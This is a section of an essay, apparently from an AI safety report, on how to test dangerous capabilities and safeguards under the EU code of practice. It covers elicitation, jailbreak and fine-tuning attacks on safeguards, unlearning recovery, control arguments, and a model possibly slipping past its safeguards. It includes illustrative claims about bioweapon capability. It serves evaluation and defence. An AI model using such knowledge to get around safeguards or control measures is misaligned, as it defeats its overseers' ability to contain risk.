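The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is for developers of the most advanced models. It requires state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning methods of bringing out what a model can do, such as fine-tuning. At a minimum, developers must match the elicitation that the relevant attackers could manage.

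Testers must also have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. They need enough time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. They also need enough engineering support to spot refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

Under a separate provision covering the gates, the more a developer relies on a particular safeguard in deciding to accept a risk, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard, including under jailbreaks or fine-tuning attacks. The developer must also consider whether the safeguard will become less effective over time.

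These provisions keep measurements of ability separate from measurements of safeguards, which the evidence on refusal and unlearning calls for. However, the code doesn't specify how much effort is enough. A developer that assumes unskilled attackers could meet the minimum for elicitation with much weaker tests than OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may also show compliance in other ways, and enforcement by the European Commission starts on August 2, 2026.

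### When a gate is enough

Blocking the start of a behavior can be enough when the developer controls access, watches for failures and can respond to them. This matters most for abilities that legitimate users need, such as finding software flaws.

Clymer and colleagues think control arguments can be strong, partly because a developer's testers have advantages over attackers. The testers know how the safeguards work, can keep trying new approaches without being shut out, and can use AI to help. The bounty results from Cunningham and colleagues are good evidence of this kind because the researchers specify what counted as a failure and how many hours people spent looking for one.

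The case for gates weakens as models become more capable, because a model might find ways around its safeguards that no tester had considered. Clymer and colleagues doubt that testers could keep up with a system that plans better than people do.

None of this turns a gate into evidence of inability, and neither does a failed attempt at recovery. Suppose a tester spends effort B trying to restore an ability, and the least effort that would succeed is C. If the attempt fails, the tester has learned only that

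C > B

for the methods tried. This protects against an attacker who would spend A if A is well below B and the attacker has no better method. The choice of B matters a great deal, as the recovery curve for the unlearning method LOCUS showed. A single successful recovery, on the other hand, is enough to refute a claim of inability at that level of effort.

### Rewriting an overbroad claim

Suppose a developer announces that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. As evidence, it reports that the model refused 998 of 1,000 harmful requests in the company's chat service. It also reports that after unlearning, the model scored 27% on four-option questions about hazardous biology, and that 50 steps of fine-tuning raised this only to 31%. (These figures are illustrative.)

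The refusals say nothing about ability. The low score is a little more relevant, but the developer used a small amount of one kind of training and never looked at written answers. A claim that fits this evidence would be:

"In our chat service, the model refused 998 of 1,000 plainly worded harmful requests. We have not tested it against people who adapt their requests to get past its safeguards. After unlearning, it scored close to chance on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and 50 steps of fine-tuning on related papers raised its score by four points. We do not know what someone with the weights could achieve with more training."

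To say something stronger about the weights, the developer would have to choose an attacker and match that attacker's effort. It could train away the refusals, spend $1 million on several kinds of further training, including on papers about the subject, and have experts grade the written answers. If the model still did no better than models that anyone can already download, the developer could say:

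"Our testers had the model's weights and $1 million of computing, and they could not make the model more useful for the tasks we tested than the best open model available in December 2026. They tried supervised training, reinforcement learning and direct changes to the model's activations. We will repeat the comparison if a cheaper or more effective method appears."

If a repeated test shows that the risk has changed, the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw the model, provided it has kept the weights private. Once it has released them, it can only tell people about the change, because it can't take back the copies.
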